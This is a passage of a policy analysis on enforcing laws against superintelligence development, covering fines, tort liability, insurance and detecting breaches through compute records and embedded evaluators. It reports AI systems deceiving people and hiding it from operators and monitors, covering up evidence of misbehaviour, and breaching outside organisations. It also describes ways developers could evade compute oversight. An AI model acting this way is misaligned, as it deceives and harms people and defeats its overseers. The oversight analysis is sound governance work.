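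The drawback of approval is that it gives officials the power that a vague statute would otherwise leave to prosecutors and juries. They may approve too much because the companies know more than they do, or too little because nobody blames them if blocking a model prevents the discovery of a medicine. The law can limit this by requiring written reasons, setting deadlines and allowing appeals. The Standard reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, so the US federal government would have to reverse its policy before it could require approval.

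## Setting penalties that deter

A company may know what the law forbids and break it anyway because the profit is worth the risk. A drafter therefore has to work out how large a penalty must be to deter violations, and whether the offender could pay it.

### How large a fine has to be

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. For a company that cares only about its average profit, deterrence requires:

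> Chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the offence

Suppose a company could gain $10 billion by secretly automating its research, and the government has a 20% chance of catching and punishing it. To deter the company, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion ÷ 0.2, or $50 billion. If the government could collect only $30 billion from the company, the expected penalty would be 0.2 × $30 billion, or $6 billion, even if the statute set a higher penalty. On average, the company would come out $4 billion ahead by breaking the law. Officials would have to raise the chance of punishment above one in three to deter it, for example through better inspections.

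Delay weakens a fine further. If the company gets its $10 billion now, pays five years later after an investigation and appeals, and discounts future money at 10% a year, the fine would have to exceed about $80 billion.

The fines in current American proposals are much smaller. The 2025 Senate bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which would take 137 years to reach $50 billion. That fine is for avoiding a testing programme, and companies may gain less than $10 billion by avoiding it. A court could also set a higher daily amount. But a ban on automated research with the same minimum fine would be very weak.

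For a company that is indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the penalty. Becker notes that judges widely believe offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, and he shows that this would be true of people who like taking risks. The evidence he cites concerns felonies such as robbery and burglary, so it may not apply to AI companies, though some of their founders have taken large risks.

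Becker's condition sets the penalty by the offender's gain, which suits an activity the legislature never wants to happen. A legislature could instead set it by the harm, so that companies go ahead only when their gain exceeds the harm. If automated research did $4 billion of harm, a harm-based fine would be $20 billion, and a company with $10 billion to gain would break the law and risk the fine. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, treats both approaches as special cases of a more general rule that also counts the cost of punishing people. Someone drafting a ban on superintelligence presumably doesn't want companies to buy permission, so the gain is the better basis for the penalty.

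### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

Harm-based liability has the same problem with offenders who can't pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. Even under strict liability, the company can lose only its $100 billion, so its expected loss is $1 billion.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives a smaller example. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would make him liable for $30,000. Such a person is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages. Shavell argues that judgment-proof people take on dangerous activities that aren't worth the risk to society, and take too little care while doing them.

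The AI company might be able to halve its risk, to 0.5%, with a security system that costs $2 billion. The system would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it is well worth buying from society's point of view. But it would save the company only $500 million in expected liability, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

Shavell finds that negligence reduces this problem because a company that takes reasonable care escapes liability. Suppose the security system costs $800 million and courts would treat buying it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the system saves the company only $500 million, which is less than its price. Under negligence, it removes the whole $1 billion of expected liability, so the company buys it. But the company then pays nothing for the remaining 0.5% risk, which carries an expected harm of $5 billion, so it has no reason to look for a second safety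 measure or to ask whether the project is worth doing.

Limited liability, under which shareholders can lose no more than they invested, lets owners reduce their exposure further. If the company moved the project into a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, its expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $10 million, although the danger to the public would be the same. American courts sometimes make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, but a drafter who wants this to happen reliably should write it into the statute.

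A company's high market value only partly protects victims. An opinion article in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, which on paper would cover $1 trillion of damage. But that valuation depends on future earnings, and investors would expect far less from a company whose product had just caused a catastrophe. The article adds that Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. In a bankruptcy, the infrastructure suppliers could compete with victims for the remaining assets.

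Some harm is too large for anyone to pay for. If an engineered virus killed ten million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $100 trillion, nearly the world's yearly economic output. A worse disaster might leave no working court to hear the claims, or no survivors to bring them. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, ordinary liability leaves out most of the risk that a compute cap is meant to address.

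### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks lawmakers can fix this by making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. His plan combines strict liability, punitive damages for near misses and compulsory insurance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) sets out this plan in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly.

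American law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* Weil proposes treating frontier AI in much the same way. He prefers strict liability to negligence partly because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Another reason is that negligence law would only make developers adopt well-established safety practices, and nobody yet has practices that make very capable AI reliably safe. Strict liability gives developers a reason to invent better practices, because they must pay for any harm they cause.

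Shavell's result counts against this choice when a developer can't pay in full, because strict liability then gives it less reason to take a known precaution. The other two parts of Weil's plan are meant to make developers bear more of the cost.

Punitive damages are money a court awards beyond the victim's loss. Weil would award them when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, but the circumstances suggest it could easily have caused harm that nobody could pay for. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its operators and from a second AI system monitoring it. The drug then makes the participants seriously ill.

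Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would have done $1 trillion of harm on average.

> Compensation = 100 × $100,000 = $10 million
>
> Expected catastrophic harm = 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion
>
> Punitive damages per participant = $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million

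The company pays $2.01 billion in all. Weil reasons that the people who used the system probably could not have known that it would fail on this small scale, and that it might instead have hidden its behaviour until it could do much more damage.

The $2 billion award in this example is the right size only if every such use of AI leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If only one in ten does, a company planning to use the system would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. By Becker's reasoning, the award would have to be ten times as large, or $20 billion, which would bankrupt many developers. Punitive damages therefore reduce the judgment-proof problem but do not remove it.

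The third part is compulsory insurance. Before deploying a model, a developer would need a policy or enough capital of its own, and the required cover would rise as the model gained potentially dangerous capabilities. Insurers would charge more for riskier systems, so the developer would pay for the risk immediately, and a reckless company would have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. Weil acknowledges that this is partly regulation in advance. He was still presenting all three parts in a February 2026 talk announced as Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

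### Causation, insurance and the jury's estimate

A victim who sues has to show who caused the harm. Weil thinks this will usually be easier with AI than with climate change, where nobody can trace a flood to one company's emissions. If Meta published a model and terrorists used a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court might hold Meta liable. But Weil accepts that no court would hold Meta liable if Chinese laboratories learned from its model, OpenAI rushed to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system hurt someone. Because of cases like this, he suggests that direct regulation of open models may be necessary.

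The distilled model described earlier is a harder case. The start-up trained it on answers from another company's model, and a user attacks a power grid with it. The start-up probably can't pay for the damage. The company that trained the original model can, but it may not have known about the copying. A statute should state whether the original developer shares the liability, and whether a criminal's decision to misuse the model ends that liability.

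Another objection is that the plan depends on near misses. If none occurs before the catastrophe, nobody pays the punitive damages. Developers might also learn to prevent the small, embarrassing failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil agrees that this danger is real. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent more of the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. In the clinical trial, punitive damages would be small if the cheapest fix were a filter that blocked dishonest recruitment letters, and larger if it were a general method of detecting deception. A jury would have to decide which was the case, and developers might find its decision hard to predict.

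Insurers, like companies, can't pay for the largest catastrophes. Suppose the company with the 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe buys $20 billion of cover. The expected insured loss is $200 million, only 2% of the expected harm, so a premium based on that loss would make the project look far safer than it is. Requiring $1 trillion of cover wouldn't help, because no insurer could pay such a claim. Punitive damages for near misses could give insurers a reason to include the larger risk in their premiums, but California and New York generally don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so a drafter who wants to use this approach there would have to change that rule.

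Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Weil would accept some refusals, arguing that a developer that can't convince any insurer its system is safe shouldn't deploy it. That makes less sense if insurers refuse because they lack data, rather than because they have judged the system dangerous, since they would then reject safe systems too.

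Shavell explains why such insurance would have to be compulsory. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne, so he may prefer to go without. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also warns that insurance requirements can shut out people with few assets whose projects would be worthwhile, and that insurance makes people less careful if the insurer can't observe how much care they take. An AI insurer could check that a developer keeps its model in a secure data centre, but checking whether the model deceives its operators would be much harder.

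Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggest the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model. It required nuclear operators to buy insurance and limited their liability, leaving the public to bear losses above the limit. Weil rejects this model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe and regulators can require it, while no equivalent set of rules exists for very capable AI. He wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes so that they have a reason to reduce that risk.

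The objection about courts is the most serious. In the clinical trial example, the whole award depends on the jury's figure of 0.2%. If the jury had chosen 0.02%, the punitive damages would have been $200 million, and at 2%, $20 billion. There is no record of past catastrophes to show which figure is right. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, including a regulator's choice of how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. This is a good answer to someone who would rather leave the estimate to a regulator, but a regulator can correct a bad estimate the following year, while a company has to pay a final judgment even if the jury's estimate was wrong.

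The US Constitution may also prevent awards of this kind. Each participant in Weil's example receives punitive damages of 200 times their compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. It had upheld a ratio of 526 to 1 in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the potential harm was much greater than the actual harm. But in *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm in this comparison is harm to the plaintiff, and the catastrophe in Weil's example would mostly harm other people.

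Weil recognises that courts dislike high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages, and that current doctrine requires malice or recklessness, which victims of AI could rarely prove. He says state courts or legislatures could remove the malice or recklessness requirement. They could not, however, overrule the Supreme Court on ratios. A legislature might do better to make the extra $2 billion a civil fine payable to the government, although the constitutional ban on excessive fines would then apply.

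### Prison, dissolution and fines tied to turnover

The Sanders and Casar bill is harsher than Weil's approach because it would punish people for the prohibited work itself. Sanders and Casar compare the bill's maximum sentence of 20 years in prison to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms and fines would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside a company, who break the law recklessly. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the offence.

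The "corporate death penalty" is less clear. In *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, Stoll reported in early September that Sanders's office had not explained how it would work or whether the government would liquidate the company's assets. Ganglani (2026), in the blog post *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written after the bill was introduced, describes it as dissolution by a court.

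Dissolving a company is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, because the owners can't lose more than the company is worth. The table compares penalties for two companies that could each gain $10 billion from a violation, with a 20% chance of punishment. One is worth $30 billion with a yearly turnover of $10 billion, and the other is worth $100 billion with a yearly turnover of $30 billion.

| Penalty | Expected cost to the $30 billion company | Expected cost to the $100 billion company |
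|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for a year | $73 million | $73 million |
| 7% of turnover | $140 million | $420 million |
| $60 billion fine | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Dissolution | $6 billion | $20 billion |

Only the last two penalties deter the larger company, and none deters the smaller one. Dissolution does stop a company from offending again, which a fine might not. But if a court sold the company's assets to repay its creditors, a rival could buy the prohibited system. Under the September summary, the new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and a dissolution clause should require this before any sale.

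The 7% figure comes from the EU's AI Act, which sets fines for its most serious breaches at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Tying a fine to turnover keeps it from becoming trivial for a large company. But turnover doesn't measure what a company gains from an offence, and a laboratory with billions from investors and no products has almost no turnover, so its maximum fine would be €35 million. A drafter could fix this by basing the percentage on turnover, yearly research spending or market value, whichever is highest.

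Very severe penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is harsh. If raising a fine from $50 billion to $100 billion cut the chance of punishment from 20% to 8%, the expected penalty would fall from $10 billion to $8 billion. Prosecutors also have reason to hesitate before destroying a company. In 2002, they charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice in the Enron case. The firm collapsed, most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

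Prison helps with the judgment-proof problem because people who can't pay a large enough fine can still lose their freedom. Suppose an executive would earn $200 million from the illegal project. With a 20% chance of punishment, a fine would have to exceed $1 billion to deter her, which is probably more than she has. Her employer might also pay the fine for her, but nobody else can serve her prison sentence. Becker points out that prison burdens society as well as the offender, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one to the other, so it makes sense to use fines first and add prison only when fines alone wouldn't deter.

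The 20 years is a maximum, and an executive thinking about the risk would consider the sentence she was likely to get. Because the same maximum applies to attempts, someone who had already started would have little legal reason to stop, so a drafter might add:

> A person who stops the prohibited work and reports it before an investigation begins shall not be liable to imprisonment for that work.

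The Common Dreams article proposes civil and criminal liability for company leaders who carelessly vouch for a model's safety or go ahead despite safety findings. Neither the company nor its insurers could pay on their behalf. This targets the people who make the decision, but it could discourage them from asking for safety findings. To prevent that, the law would also have to require safety tests.

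American law sometimes punishes executives who did not know about an offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket president whose company had stored food in a rat-infested warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent it. His fine was $250. Courts would probably be much more reluctant to uphold a long prison sentence on that basis, which is one reason the bill requires recklessness.

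### When penalties stop lawful work

A penalty large enough to deter a $10 billion offence can also deter companies from lawful work. This over-deterrence is worst where companies can't tell exactly what the law covers. Ganglani gives the example of recursive self-improvement, which in a weak form could include the software many developers use every day to search automatically for good training settings.

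Suppose a lawful project is worth $300 million to a company, but a court might wrongly treat it as prohibited. The company will go ahead only if the chance of this mistake times the penalty is less than $300 million. The drafter therefore needs a penalty within these limits:

> Gain from the offence ÷ chance of punishing it < penalty < value of the lawful project ÷ chance of punishing it by mistake

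In the running example, the lower limit is $50 billion. If the chance of a mistake is 3%, the upper limit is $300 million ÷ 0.03, or $10 billion, so no penalty can deter the offence without also stopping the lawful project. If a clearer definition reduces the chance of a mistake to 0.3%, the upper limit rises to $100 billion, and any fine between $50 billion and $100 billion works. A drafter who can't make the definition clearer has to give up some deterrence or some lawful research.

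Prison makes this harder. An engineer on the lawful project might face only a 1% chance of a wrongful five-year sentence, but she would bear all that risk herself while receiving a small part of the project's value, so she may well take another job. The recklessness requirement should reassure her somewhat, and written guidance or prior approval would reassure her more. The law could also keep prison for the clearest cases, such as running a fully automated laboratory after an official order to stop, and use moderate fines for cases near the edge of the definition.

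Harm-based liability can over-deter too. Weil argues that strict liability, properly applied, discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. This is true if the developer receives most of the benefits. Suppose a medical model would produce $3 billion of benefits and $1 billion of expected harm, and the company would earn $500 million of the benefits. Society gains from the model, but a company that pays for all the harm loses money by releasing it. Weil would solve this with grants, tax credits or prizes for valuable kinds of AI, so that developers still pay for the harm they cause. The legislature would then have to identify the valuable projects and fund them. If it introduced the liability without the subsidies, developers would abandon some of these projects.

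### Liability law in Europe and the United States

Neither the European Union nor the United States has adopted anything like Weil's full plan. The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest on strict liability. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective AI system can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence.

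The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive makes this easier by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the claimant shows they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise.

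The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes, and companies can't claim under it. If an AI system caused a blackout, an injured householder could sue the developer under the directive, but a company whose factory lost a week's production could not. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, provides no punitive damages for near misses and does not require insurance.

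The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bringing negligence claims over AI. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's failure to take care had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so that October. Negligence claims therefore still depend on each member state's law.

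In the United States, liability for AI comes mostly from state tort law. Weil's summary of his research, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, finds that current law falls short because it requires victims to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. Victims can sometimes avoid having to prove negligence by suing over a defective product, but American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

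Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain technical information. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse. Since January 2026, California has barred companies from defending themselves by claiming that their AI system caused the harm autonomously.

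## Detecting and proving a breach

By Becker's reasoning, a penalty deters less when punishment is less likely, so a drafter has to consider how anyone would discover a breach. To enforce a compute cap, officials have to learn how much compute a project used and who used it. To enforce a ban on automated AI research, they have to learn what work took place, which system did it and what humans contributed. If the offence requires recklessness, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, they also have to prove what the company's managers knew.

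The automated laboratory described earlier shows how different these tasks are. Its 5,000 copies could run on about a thousand H100s, which draw roughly 1.4 megawatts. They would use about the same amount of power if they were answering customers' questions. An inspector would need evidence from inside the company to learn that the copies are building their own successor and that nobody is checking the work.

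### Chips, power and cloud records

Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide, as Heim, Anderljung and Belfield argue in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024). Few companies make the chips, so their sales records identify most of the first buyers. The United States already uses such information to restrict exports. The records become less useful once buyers resell the chips or rent them out. Amodei supports a chip security bill, according to thezvi. As introduced in 2025, the bill would require export-controlled chips to have a way of confirming their location.

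Electricity use limits how much computing a site can do. Ten thousand H100s need about 14 megawatts and, at full rated speed, can perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. An inspector who knew the type of chip and read the meter could rule out a breach of a 10²⁷ cap that year, but not of a 10²⁶ cap. Power readings do not help with very small sites. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treats as the limit for unmonitored use draw about 22 kilowatts, less than an ordinary supermarket.

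Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. This is probably enough to estimate how much compute a customer uses and to tell large-scale training from inference. For example, a cluster running inference for users has constant internet traffic, while one training a model mostly reads data stored on site.

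The paper proposes that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers tell the government and cut off those who break the rules, much as banks must identify customers and act against illicit payments. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force, had begun to set up part of this system for foreign customers. But without the customer's code and data, a cloud provider can't tell what a model trained on or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The paper would apply the same duties to companies that use their own data centres.

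Developers' own reports, which EU law already requires for large runs, are the most direct source for the size of a run. Officials can check them against the other records, but only roughly. Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation, using 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but reports half that amount. The false figure implies 20% utilisation, which is within the range that Denain and Wu assume for real training runs, so the company would merely look inefficient.

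Hardware-based verification could be more precise, but it is still mostly a proposal. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the developer's account of its runs. If an undeclared run used 1% of a company's chips, the chance of finding at least one of them would be:

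> 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95% for a sample of 300 chips

The same sample size would be enough for a company with ten thousand chips or a million. However, the inspectors would have to trust the snapshots and know where all the chips were. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield discuss chips that can make fast connections to only a few other chips, which would hinder large training runs, but such chips did not exist when they wrote. They also discuss a digital "start switch" that several parties control together, which they call more speculative.

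### One large run or several small ones

A company's total compute is easier to observe than how the company divided it among training runs. Suppose a company has five data centres, each training on 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 60 days. Each site performs 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a total of about 2 × 10²⁶. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run, training five separate models would be legal, but training a single model across all five sites would use about twice the limit. The chip purchases and power bills would be the same in both cases.

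Data traffic between the sites might reveal a shared run, but developers can reduce that traffic. Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *DiLoCo* (2023), had eight groups of chips train a small language model together while communicating 500 times less than the standard method requires. If a company rented the five sites from different cloud providers, each provider would see only a fifth of the run. Officials would have to combine the providers' records and probably inspect the code or the finished models.

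A yearly cap on R&D compute avoids this problem because it applies to the total, however the company divides it. But officials then have to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. Traffic patterns could help, although experiments that run existing models may look like ordinary inference.

### Records and reports from inside the company

Most of the evidence that a company breached an activity rule is in its internal records, such as instructions to AI agents, changes to training code and staff messages. A well-drafted rule can also create evidence. If the law requires a named employee to review each change to a successor model's training, the company has to record the approvals. If an employee approved 300 changes in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each, the company would find it hard to argue that the reviews were proper.

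The records may be unreliable if AI systems can alter them. METR warned in October that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended protecting monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. An activity rule should therefore require logs that neither the researchers nor their AI agents can edit.

Companies also decide what to tell the public. Anthropic's model and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but in a September essay quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Length doesn't guarantee good evidence either. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey whose problems included its sample size and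 question framing.

A report can also be accurate about what happened but misleading about why. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists Nathan Calvin's objection to a letter Anthropic sent to Congress about incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. In the letter, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and it later walked this back. Under a law that depends on intent or on what an AI system was trying to do, that distinction could decide the case.

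### How long incidents took to come out

Several incidents in 2026 show how slowly information can reach the authorities. In June, an OpenAI agent reached a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government in September. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

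A duty to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery would have brought OpenAI's notice to Australia forward to August. It would not have shortened the roughly two months before OpenAI discovered the incident. To shorten that period, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents and review the records promptly. The delay matters more as AI development speeds up. If a company can build a successor every 30 days, it could build three new generations before a report that is three months late arrives.

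The companies eventually disclosed or confirmed these incidents, so self-reporting did work in these cases. But the cases don't reveal how many other incidents the companies missed, or noticed and didn't report. The dates alone don't show that anyone delayed on purpose. The cases also don't show how companies would behave under a ban that carried prison terms, which could make them monitor their systems more closely or report less.

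These incidents are also easier to discover than most breaches of an activity rule would be, because the victim may notice when an agent enters its system. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A company that secretly automates its research may have no outside victim to report it.

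Two separate searches would give a better idea of what remains hidden. Suppose a company's staff find eight incidents in its records, outside investigators find five, and two incidents are on both lists. The staff found two of the investigators' five, or 40%, so their eight are perhaps 40% of the total:

> Estimated total = 8 × 5 ÷ 2 = 20 incidents

The two groups have found 11 different incidents between them, so about nine remain undiscovered. This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that the searches are independent and that all incidents are equally easy to find. If both groups tend to find the same obvious incidents, the true total is higher.

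### Whistleblowers and outside audits

An employee can report prohibited work that has no victim and leaves no unusual trace in the power or chip records. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who saw the automated laboratory running might not qualify, so an activity rule should protect anyone who reports a breach to the regulator.

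Employees who talk to outsiders risk their careers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. The stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He doesn't say whether the firings were justified, but thinks they could discourage other employees from talking to outsiders.

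Rewards can offset some of the risk of reporting a breach. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. Suppose an engineer would lose $20 million in shares by reporting her employer. A 10% share of a $1 billion fine is $100 million, so if her report had a 20% chance of leading to that fine, her expected reward would be $20 million, equal to her loss. Large rewards could also attract false reports, which the regulator would have to sort through.

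Outside auditors need something definite to check. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An activity rule can avoid part of this difficulty by giving auditors a narrower question to answer, such as whether any model changed the training code last month without a named person's approval.

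The timing of an audit matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo Research hopes to provide embedded evaluators, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing is sound. Under a ban on automated research, the offence occurs before there is a finished successor to test.

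### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and their results. He cited as a precedent the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

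In October, Anthropic began giving METR, an outside evaluator, employee-level access, starting with six METR employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have office space, company computers, and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material, or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

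These terms are better for METR than those of an earlier arrangement, under which *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an August report. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

The best evidence so far of what deeper access can reveal comes from two reports that METR published on 5 November. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work was separate from the embedded-evaluator commitment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same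 document called a speed-up of more than a factor of two plausible.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it found that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this, so METR's access beyond that report was useful.

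"Plausible" is well short of what a criminal court requires. METR had spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's data, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but much of the evidence was open to several interpretations. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A jury could find it very hard to decide whether a company had crossed such a threshold.

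The public also can't check much of the work. Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cover most of the evidence METR found most informative, and McCandlish accepted that they made the findings harder to check. Redactions needn't weaken enforcement if the law lets regulators with a duty of confidentiality read the full version.

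On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish what employees say only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. METR had also asked to examine internal incidents.

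Mowshowitz welcomes the work but says it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the assessors have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can interview. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is his most important objection for a drafter. He thinks the evaluator commitments have "not entirely survived contact with reality", partly because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect.

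His criticism is fair if the standard is the access the companies promised. It doesn't show that the evaluators, who have had only a few weeks, will find nothing useful. Some of the restrictions look avoidable. In a pilot early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

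Voluntary evaluators have a more basic weakness as enforcers, because the company chooses them and sets the terms of their access. A company that planned to break the law could pick a narrow topic or end the arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. A statute could go further by having the regulator appoint them, and could add:

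> An evaluator who finds evidence of prohibited work shall send it to the Department in full within 72 hours. No contract may prevent this.

Regulators may fail to act even when they have a legal right of access. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

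### When an easier breach to spot justifies a cruder rule

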